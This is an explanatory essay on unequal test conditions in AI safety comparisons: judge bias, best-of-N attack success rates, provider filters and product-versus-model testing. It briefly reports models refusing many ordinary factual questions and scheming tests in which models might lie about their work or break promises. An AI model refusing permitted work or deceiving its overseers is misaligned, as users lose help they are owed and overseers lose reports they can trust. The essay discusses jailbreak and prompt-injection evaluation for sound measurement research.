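# Unequal Test Conditions in AI Safety Comparisons

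## What a safety comparison holds fixed and what it leaves unequal

A safety comparison gives two or more language models a set of risky requests, counts how often each one responds unsafely, and ranks them by that count. A language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. Developers publish these comparisons in the reports that accompany new models, and academic groups publish them as benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions with a scoring rule. Abraham and Bucknall note in *Silent Updates* (2026) that regulators, researchers and companies that build on the models increasingly treat the results as evidence.

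A safety test score describes how a system behaved under particular circumstances. A system is a model together with the software, instructions, tools and filters through which people use it. Test text enters the model through some piece of software, often with instructions added before it and sometimes through a filter, and the people who later use the model will do so through different software with different instructions. Safety comparisons usually conclude that model A is safer than model B, but whether the scores support a conclusion about the models depends on the circumstances in which each one was tested.

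### From test item to ranking

A test begins with an item, a single question or task, such as a request for help in creating a phishing website. Around the items the evaluator designs a protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), uses that word for the full set of procedures: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the models and how to score what comes back. (The Network joins nine countries and the European Union in work on methods for testing AI.)

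The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software that feeds a model its inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. It does little when the test is a plain question, but it matters far more when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office assistants that could list, read and write files. At each turn the harness gave the model an observation of the workspace, checked the model's proposed action against the permissions, carried it out and reported the result. A model without permission to write files cannot corrupt one, so whoever writes the harness determines much of what can go wrong.

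A model's answers to the same prompt can vary because models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. The International Network warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero because of how providers process requests in batches.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as unsafe. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Each model's average over 2,680 prompts determined its rank. Other studies report a refusal rate, which is the share of requests that a model declines, or an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals counted as achieved. The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova,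 Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it counts goals, so fifty attempts at one goal with a single success may count as one goal achieved.

Using the same judge can still treat systems unequally. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Its mistakes are more often false alarms for one system and more often missed failures for the other, so on average it reports failure rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured harmful rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the prompt. Two published scores may therefore differ only because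 their judges were given differently worded prompts.

A low unsafe rate can also mean that the model failed to do anything. When Bisconti and colleagues moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 into a harness based on Codex, the company's coding agent, the attack success rate fell to 3.8%, but the model also did less of the harmless work. They therefore consider low unsafe rates hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how well the model handles ordinary tasks.

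### The conditions that can differ

The configuration is the full set of conditions under which an evaluator tests a model: the prompts, history, tools and settings. Two evaluators can use the same test items and model name but run different configurations.

Some of the differences are in what the model reads. Input length is the number of tokens a model receives before it answers, including any documents or earlier messages. Conversation history is the earlier messages supplied with the latest one. In *Boiling the Frog*, a conversation runs to as many as 20 turns, with harmless edits first and the risky instruction later, so giving a model the risky instruction alone would be a different test. Prompt format covers wording, language and layout, including whether the model writes freely or picks from listed answers.

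The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's messages, needs particular scrutiny because people who use a benchmark rarely see it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) provides a small example. It tested a Qwen model and a Gemma model through the same hosting company, but the client software added a line to Qwen's system prompt that was meant to switch off extended reasoning. The line was present even in the condition that was supposed to have no safety prompt. Gemma got no such line, so the two models were tested with different system prompts. The study discloses the added line, which may have had no effect.

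Test conditions can also differ in the tools a model may use and, less obviously, in the number of attempts allowed. The number of attempts can have a large effect. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods in which one method got a single scored response per goal and the other got 392. If an attack works 1% of the time on a given goal, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. That comparison concerned attacks on one model, but the same arithmetic applies when two models face different numbers of tries.

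Test conditions can also differ in the output limit, the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. A tight limit can cut a response off before the harmful part. Length may also affect the judge: Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured attack success fell as responses got longer, plausibly because the judge's error rate changed. For agents, the corresponding limit is the token budget for the whole run. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. An evaluator who gave only one model the larger budget would have changed what that model could do, including on harmful tasks.

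The provider controls the remaining conditions. Many companies run filters that stop a request before it reaches the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but their providers' moderation had blocked every prompt before it reached them. The other twelve models were judged on their own behavior and scored between 0.17 and 0.89. The two perfect scores describe the services a customer would buy, so they can't show how the two models would have answered or which of them is safer. Filters can also differ for the same model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default to OpenAI models that lack it when a customer uses OpenAI's own API (application programming interface, the connection through which software sends requests).

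A model's name may not identify the model being tested. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) records that Google redirected requests from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and disclosed this on its website but not in the responses, where an auditor would have needed it. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluation.

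An evaluator who controls the hardware can remove most of these inequalities. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) ran eleven downloadable models locally with no filters, no system prompt, extended reasoning turned off and identical sampling settings. Evaluators cannot do this with models that a company offers only as a service. Readers usually cannot reconstruct the test conditions afterwards either. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from public reports on all kinds of evaluation, including safety. In 96.5% of them, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Missing settings do not prove that the conditions were unequal, but without them readers cannot rule it out.

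### Unequal conditions and unequal effects

A safety comparison can have two problems, confounds and interactions. A confound is a condition that differs between the models and could cause the difference in their scores. An interaction occurs when the same condition affects models differently, so it can arise even when every model is tested identically.

An invented example shows both. Suppose an evaluator could measure exactly how often two models respond unsafely to short and to long inputs, with no sampling error:

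| | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% unsafe | 30% unsafe |
| Model B | 20% unsafe | 25% unsafe |

Now suppose the evaluator tests A on long inputs and B on short ones. A comes out at 30% and B at 20%, so B looks safer by 10 points. Some of that gap comes from the models and some from the length, and a little algebra separates them:

A long − B short = (A long − B long) + (B long − B short)

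30 − 20 = (30 − 25) + (25 − 20) = 5 + 5

The first bracket compares the two models under the same conditions. The second measures only how longer inputs affect B, so half of B's apparent lead reflects input length rather than a difference between the models.

Testing both models at the same input length removes the confound, but which model looks safer still depends on the length. B is safer by 5 points on long inputs, and A is safer by 10 on short ones. Each result is correct for its own condition. A change of condition that swaps which of two models looks safer is called a rank reversal. Here it results from an interaction between model and input length, since longer inputs add 20 points to A's unsafe rate and only 5 to B's.

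The interaction also undermines the tidy split into 5 and 5. The same misleading gap divides just as correctly by another route:

A long − B short = (A long − A short) + (A short − B short)

30 − 20 = (30 − 10) + (10 − 20) = 20 − 10

By this calculation, length contributes 20 points and A is safer by 10 points. If length had added the same amount to both models' unsafe rates, the two routes would have agreed, and an evaluator who knew that amount could have subtracted it from the unfair result. But length adds 20 points to A's rate and 5 to B's, an interaction of 15 points, so there is no single correction to subtract. Which model is safer for a particular user depends on that user's mix of inputs. If a fraction w of them are long, A's unsafe rate is 10 + 20w and B's is 20 + 5w. These rates are equal when w is two thirds, so A is safer for a user with a smaller share of long inputs and B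 is safer for one with a larger share.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that all 13 models were more willing to refuse under instructions that favored refusing than under instructions that favored answering. Their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones changed less, and less consistently. An evaluator who gave the stricter instructions to only one model would probably make that model look safer, whichever it was, and this would confound the comparison. The size of the shift may differ between models.

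*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) provides a clearer example of an interaction. The study measured how chatbots behave in conversations that can feed a user's delusions. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice the intensity of negative behavior through the API as in the chat product, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than in chat. Testing both models through the API treats them equally but exaggerates the difference between them for anyone who uses the chat product, so an interaction can mislead even when it doesn't reverse a ranking.

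The evidence on rewording requests is weaker. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), translating requests into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate by 5.9 points, while phrasing them indirectly lowered DeepSeek-V3's. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model. But only 6 of the 20 effects tested were statistically significant, and the samples were too small to detect modest effects.

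Researchers disagree about how to handle unequal test conditions, partly because they want to support different claims. One view is that evaluators should test every model in a shared setup, with one configuration for all, so that any remaining gap is due to the models. Chouldechova and colleagues give formal requirements for when attack success rates are comparable at all. Another view is that evaluators should test systems as people use them, often in the native setup that the developer supplies or recommends. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) supports this view, having found systematic differences between the API and chatbot versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A more skeptical view is that only configurations can be ranked. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) provides a basis for it by measuring how often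 a change of settings reverses the order of two models. The most optimistic view is that large gaps can be trusted even where small ones cannot. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) supports it with the finding that the safest and least safe of 13 models mostly kept their places across evaluation conditions, while one in the middle moved through nine places.

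## The case for giving every model the same test

The simplest argument for a shared setup is that it removes confounds, since conditions that are the same for both models can't explain a gap between their scores. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask the more basic question of what an attack success rate measures. They argue that two rates support a claim about safety only if they accurately measure comparable things. Most of their examples compare attack methods, but they apply the same reasoning to comparisons of models.

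### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose attacks succeed against model A 40% of the time and against model B 65% of the time. These rates describe one set of requests, settings and responses, but the claim that A is safer than B also covers requests that nobody tried. Chouldechova and colleagues use two terms from statistics for this distinction. The estimate is the test result. The estimand is the quantity the evaluator wants to know, such as the probability that the model complies with a harmful request drawn from some defined population of requests. Anyone who uses two success rates to decide which model is safer is comparing two estimands, and the rates are only evidence about them.

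Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy with medicine. If researchers followed patients on a standard treatment for three years and patients on a new treatment for two, the new treatment might well show a higher survival rate, even in a trial large enough to rule out chance. The comparison would still be worthless, because patients on the new treatment had one year less in which to die. Adding patients would make both survival rates more precise but wouldn't correct for the missing year. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that no reasonable medical study would do this, but that the equivalent is common in tests of AI systems.

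They define the estimand with a threat model, a term from computer security for a description of the attacker and of what counts as a successful attack. The success criteria define which responses are unsafe. For a request to help create a phishing website, they specify whether general advice about fake login pages counts or only a working page does. The distribution of goals defines which harmful requests matter and how much weight each gets, such as how much phishing matters relative to weapons. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and any limits on the method, including whether the attacker gets one try or several hundred. If an evaluator leaves any of these open, readers cannot tell what the resulting percentage measures.

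A definition of an unsafe response can be precise and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who defines an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

From this they derive two requirements that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the estimands. Measurement validity means that the scores accurately measure those estimands. The trial with unequal follow-up lacks conceptual coherence. A trial that followed everyone for three years but missed many deaths in one of the two groups would lack measurement validity. A shared setup helps mainly with coherence, because it gives every model the same goals and conditions.

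### One output against 392

The main case study is the comparison mentioned earlier, in which an older automated attack got one scored output per goal and a newer one got 392. In 2023 Huang and colleagues ran both on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The older attack had a success rate of 31% and their new one 89%, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. The model and the judge were the same for both, but a separate scoring model picked the most promising of the newer attack's 392 outputs for the judge. So the 31% estimates how often a single output is unsafe, while the 89% roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 outputs is.

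By the same arithmetic, an attack with an independent 1% chance of success on each try, whatever the goal, would score about 1% under the older attack's rule and 98% under the newer one's. Even with a 0.1% chance, it would score 32% under the newer rule. The newer attack may still have been better, but we can't tell from these numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. The older attack had generated 500 candidate prompts per goal before arriving at its final one, so an evaluator could score it on the best of 392 of those.

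They then measured how much repetition contributes by drawing 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of 49 sampling settings. On the 13B model, a single response was unsafe about 20% of the time under almost every setting, with a clear change only at the highest temperatures. But the best-of-49 rate, the share of requests that drew at least one unsafe response in 49 tries, rose as the settings allowed more randomness. On the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate rose too. With little randomness, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so a request that draws a safe response once will probably keep drawing safe ones. With more randomness, many requests become less likely to draw an unsafe response on any one try, but more of those that had never drawn one gain a small chance of doing so, which can add up to a large chance over 49 tries.

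Differences in temperature could also distort a comparison of models. Two models might get the same number of attempts but run at different temperatures, perhaps because each provider has its own default. Under a best-of-many rule, the model with the more random setting would tend to look less safe, even if a single answer from either model was equally likely to be safe.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used no attack. They took 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of attack methods and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a very high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In the original comparison, which allowed each attack about 50 attempts, the best attack reached 88% on this model and most stayed below 60%. The original baseline for unaltered prompts was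 only 31%, but it tried each prompt just once. Much of the apparent advantage of sophisticated attacks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

How much is harder to say, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues. They expect the two judges to agree on most responses. A similar experiment gives reason for caution about that. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. (A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer a request that it would otherwise refuse.) The share of requests with at least one success depended heavily on the judge:

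| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model with a written scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal reading by an author | about 42% |

In the same study's main test, which made each request once, the rate was zero according to all three automated judges. Repeating a request therefore seems to bring out unsafe answers that a single try misses. But some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request, and sampling at a temperature of 2.0 is likely to produce more of that than sampling at 0.8. The 83% figure probably overstates how often the model gave real help.

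Repeated tries give the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would count about 39.5% of goals as achieved over 50 tries even if every response were safe, provided its errors were independent. Over 392 tries the figure would be 98%, the same as for a model that actually complies 1% of the time, so an evaluator could not tell the two cases apart from the final percentage alone.

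### Same inputs, different judging errors

Equal inputs and equal attempts still leave the judge. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that was equally accurate on two equally unsafe systems still scored them differently. This can happen because accuracy combines two things. The true positive rate is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. When each goal gets one response, the rate that the judge will report on average is

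reported rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true positive rate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

With these error rates, the judge could also rank two unequal systems in the wrong order. The first system would look less safe than the second unless it were actually safer by more than 23 percentage points. Adding more test requests would not reduce this bias.

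The formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For both systems this gives 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50. But the evaluator needs the judge's error rates for each system separately, which normally means having people label a sample of each system's responses. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, studies of jailbreaks rarely measure these error rates, let alone report them.

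There is decent evidence that judges treat models unequally. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same work, the choice of judge changed which of two models looked safer. A rule-based judge put the success rate of an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

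*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, tested three general-purpose models as judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels. The judges' accuracy varied substantially depending on which model had written the response, and one of them, ALLaM 2, was most accurate on its own responses. A judge may also be lenient toward a model from its own family. In a check of 150 responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge and GPT-4o both rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses as safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini judge's figure was 26% and GPT-4o's was 18%. Claude's lead was therefore 14 points under the Gemini judge and 22 under GPT-4o. GPT-4o can also be wrong, so the check alone cannot show which judge was more accurate.

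Even the wording of the judge's instructions affects some models' scores more than others'. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate varied by 24.2 points across twelve versions of the instructions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1, although the responses and the judge model stayed the same. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) but safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%). DeepSeek V3 ranked last under all twelve. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which version was most accurate.

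Other results are more reassuring. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark in Bengali, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judge all 15,822 responses. The overall attack success rates were 53.6% and 50.0%, respectively, and the two judges' rankings of the models were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.981, where 1 means the same order). For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), researchers simulated judge errors 1,000 times by randomly flipping labels, and the average correlation between the simulated rankings and the original was between 0.933 and 0.975. However, as the benchmark's documentation acknowledges, random flipping cannot imitate a judge that consistently misjudges one model's responses.

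Nguyen and colleagues tested three models using three automated judges. The judges' results differed widely on which attacks worked best, but the overall order of the models stayed the same, with Vicuna 7B least safe. On five of the eight attacks, however, the order depended on the judge. In one case, the trained classifier gave Llama 2 the highest attack success rate and the other two judges gave it the lowest. These reversals are suggestive at most, because each rate is based on just 50 requests and the procedure for selecting responses also differed between judges.

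A shared judge will usually rank a long list of models in roughly the right order. It is much less reliable for two models with similar scores, and a high correlation over the whole list is little evidence that any one pair is in the right order.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations. Evaluators should define exactly what they are measuring, for example with a threat model. They should choose estimands whose comparison would support the intended claim. They should check that complying with each test request would be unsafe under their own criteria. They should also report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and correct the scores statistically where the errors differ much.

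The 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues show why the third recommendation is needed. One of the supposedly harmful requests is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that complying would clearly break the rules for one prompt and clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. On prompts like these, a model that answers a harmless question looks less safe than a model that refuses it, even when both models get the same prompts.

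Evaluators need to take these steps before the test, since many of the problems are impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not enough. They also found that published definitions of attack success rate were often ambiguous, and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. (OpenAI gives outside evaluators its own guidance on controlled comparisons.)

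### Choosing the shared condition

Equal treatment makes a comparison interpretable, but it does not tell an evaluator which condition to share. That choice can decide the ranking.

Two tests can each treat models equally and still rank them in opposite orders, for example if they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of complying with any harmful request on each try. With one try per request, the attack success rate is 20% for A and 5% for B. With 15 tries, it is still 20% for A but 54% for B. The ranking also depends on how the attempts are combined. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds, on the grounds that this measures how reliable an attack is. By that rule, B's rate over 15 tries would be practically zero and A's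 would remain at 20%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The attack that did worse with one attempt per request had taken the lead by the 15th attempt, and at 1,000 attempts its success rate was 93%, against 75% for the other. They attribute the reversal to a difference in how the chance of success was spread across the requests, as with the two invented models.

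Figures for a more recent model show how much attack success rates depend on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. In one setting, where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every target had offered the same independent 17.8% chance on each attempt, success within 200 would have been almost certain, so some targets were probably far more resistant than others. A rival model with a 30% attack success rate on a single attempt would look worse than Opus 4.6, but nobody could infer from this how the two would compare after 200 attempts.

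Evaluators can avoid choosing a single number by reporting the success rate at several. Feng and colleagues offer a cheap way of doing this. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a flexible family of curves called beta distributions. It follows that for large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks in a regular way:

share left after N attempts ≈ share left after n attempts × (n/N)^a

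The exponent a comes from the test data, and a larger value means that the remaining requests succeed after fewer attempts. From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method that takes each request's observed success frequency as its true chance was off by 12.0 points, because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times can never succeed.

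The choice of attack is harder to deal with. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two attack methods on several small models, using the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge throughout. They ran the first method in nine configurations and the second in 36. For each, they reported the success rate of the best configuration, the average over all configurations, and the share of requests for which at least one configuration worked. For two of the models the results were:

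| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| First attack, best configuration | 69% | 75% |
| First attack, average | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| First attack, any configuration | 88% | 93% |
| Second attack, best configuration | 81% | 52% |
| Second attack, average | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Second attack, any configuration | 100% | 85% |

Maple and colleagues want researchers to report all of these figures because the best configuration alone is unrepresentative and understates how many requests are vulnerable. Mistral looks safer on all three measures under the first attack and less safe on all three under the second. The first attack succeeded less often against Mistral in each of its nine configurations, so an evaluator who varied only that attack's settings might well have felt confident in a ranking that the second attack would have overturned.

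A shared attack may also be better suited to one of the models. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, one method reached a 99% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B and 72% on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts. Another method did better on GPT-4.1-mini, reaching 98% compared with 93% on Llama 3.1 8B. (Under their second judge, each method still did better on the same model as before, but the second method's gap was only about one point.) The first method relied on a model trained on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B, which may explain part of its success there.

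Evaluators also choose the success criterion. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four models on Chinese safety questions and found that ranking them by refusal rate gave a different order from ranking them by how often they answered unsafely. An evaluator who treats refusal as safety may therefore rank a different model first than one who reads the answers.

A defender of shared setups can reply that the threat model should determine how models are tested. One attempt is right if the worry is a casual user who asks once, and hundreds are right if it is a determined attacker with a script. That seems correct, and it has the advantage of making evaluators state which threat they are testing for. But then facts about attackers and users justify the setup, and treating models equally does not provide those facts. A setup chosen only because it was easy to apply to every model may not resemble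 any real use.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that repeating the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. It is not sufficient because the same questions can measure different things in two versions of a system, for example if the developer trained the newer version on the benchmark questions. It is not necessary because some comparisons need different procedures. To measure the risk of toxic speech from a system used in both English and French in Canada, an evaluator needs one definition of toxic speech that fits both settings, but the tests have to be in different languages.

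## The case for testing each system as people use it

When someone asks ChatGPT about a medicine, the answer depends on more than the model. OpenAI writes a system prompt, and it may also filter the question and the answer, supply stored information about the user, and let the model search the web. Supporters of product testing argue that a safety comparison should include all of this because it all affects whether the user comes to harm. They would test each model in its native setup and count the differences between setups as part of the result.

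Testing each system as people use it also partly solves the problem of which conditions to share. The evaluator uses each product's own system prompt, temperature and tools, so doesn't have to defend an arbitrary choice of them, but still has to choose the requests and the number of attempts.

### Safeguards outside the model

A company can make its system safer by training the model to refuse harmful requests, by putting a filter in front of the model, or both. Suppose company A's model responds unsafely to 10% of harmful requests and A runs no filter. Company B's model responds unsafely to 20%, but B's filter blocks three quarters of the requests that would have led to those responses, so B's customers see an unsafe rate of 5%. An evaluator who switches off the filter to compare the models on equal terms removes a safeguard that B relied on, and will report that A is safer, with 10% against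 20%, even though B's system is safer as customers use it, with 5% against 10%.

Evaluators often remove safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without the released versions' cyber safeguards as standard in cybersecurity evaluations. This makes sense if the evaluator wants to know what a model could do once somebody gets past the safeguards, but it is a poor way to judge which released product is safer.

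A filter seems to have protected only one of the two models in an early comparison of OpenAI's o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent both models the same 1,260 prompts, all intended to draw unsafe responses. Their software wrote three prompts for every combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 judged the responses, and the researchers then read every response it called unsafe or could not classify. They confirmed 15 unsafe responses from o3-mini (1.2%) and 151 from DeepSeek-R1 (12.0%).

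For 565 of the prompts (44.8%), OpenAI's API returned a policy violation message instead of an answer. Arrieta and colleagues believe that a filter they could not switch off caught these prompts before they reached o3-mini, and they counted all 565 as safe. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own server, without a provider's filter. They accept that they tested OpenAI's whole API and not o3-mini in isolation, although the paper's title is about which model is safer.

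o3-mini apparently received 695 of the prompts and responded unsafely to 15 of them, a rate of 2.2%. This rate isn't comparable with DeepSeek-R1's 12.0%, because the filter had probably removed many of the most blatant prompts. For the filter to explain the whole difference between the models, o3-mini would have had to respond unsafely to another 136 of the 565 blocked prompts, matching DeepSeek-R1's total of 151. That is 24% of the blocked prompts, twice DeepSeek-R1's rate over the whole set.

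The same team had previously run the prompts on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, before OpenAI's API had this filter. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, flagged 59 responses from GPT-4 and 79 from GPT-4o, compared with 161 from DeepSeek-R1, though nobody had yet checked these counts. So o3-mini would probably have been safer than this version of DeepSeek-R1 on these prompts even without the filter, but it would be wrong to attribute the tenfold gap to the model alone. Comparing the models on only the 695 prompts that reached both would be fairer, and the researchers have published the responses needed to do this.

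The study also does not compare the two products as people used them, although the researchers set out to use each model's default settings because most users would have those. They ran an unfiltered local copy of the 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 because larger versions would not run on their hardware. People who used DeepSeek's own chatbot got a much larger model, with whatever filters the company ran. The o3-mini they tested was a beta version that OpenAI had opened to outside safety testers before its release. It had a filter, which the researchers had also encountered in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), and they did not know whether the filter would remain in the public version.

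Since all the prompts were meant to be unsafe, the study also cannot show how many harmless requests the filter would have blocked.

### Settings that companies do not share

Supporters of product testing also argue, more practically, that evaluators may be unable to create identical conditions because companies offer different controls.

Anthropic, for example, lets developers send Claude requests written for OpenAI's API. According to the service's documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, OpenAI allows system and developer instructions anywhere in a conversation, while Anthropic supports only one system message, at the start. The service therefore moves all such instructions to the start and joins them. It also silently ignores most settings it doesn't support. An evaluator who sends identical requests to both companies could thus run two different tests without seeing an error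 message.

Chat products offer even less control. *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* used ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the website and notes that users there cannot set the temperature or the number of tokens. Arrieta and colleagues could not adjust o3-mini's temperature even through the API.

OpenAI and Anthropic met these obstacles in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results beside those of its own models then running in ChatGPT (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). To let the tests run, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models. The results therefore apply to the models with less protection than usual.

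The models also differed in whether they reasoned (wrote out intermediate steps) before answering. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are not, and Claude can work either way. OpenAI turned on Claude's reasoning in most tests and labeled the additional runs that didn't use it.

Neither turning reasoning on nor turning it off was a neutral choice, because reasoning did not always help. In one test, OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, then tried to talk the model into giving it. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning. In tests for scheming, where a model might break a promise or lie about its work to reach a goal, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without. An evaluator could therefore have made Opus 4 look safer in the scheming tests by turning its reasoning off.

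The tutor test also shows that treating systems equally can make a test less realistic. OpenAI's models accept a developer message, a separate set of instructions from whoever builds the application, and Claude had nothing similar. OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison to make it more direct. When OpenAI put the message back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. A business that built a tutor on GPT-4.1 could have used a developer message, so the main comparison probably understated how well its tutor would perform.

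Tools had an even larger effect. OpenAI ran two tests of factual accuracy without web browsing. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them and made more errors. On the second test, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI suggests that its models may have struggled because it had optimized them on the assumption that they could browse. With browsing on, it reports, current models do so well that the questions become almost trivial. OpenAI removed browsing deliberately, to study how models behave when they lack information. But a reader who took the results as a guide to which chatbot invents more facts would be relying on a difference that might nearly vanish in products with web search. (The scheming tests did involve tools. They put the models through 13 multi-step tasks, 100 times each.)

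Even the identical prompts did not create equal test conditions. In a test of whether users could get a model to disobey its system prompt, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed by attacking particular models. It had developed almost all of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that attacks developed against its own models may work less well on Claude.

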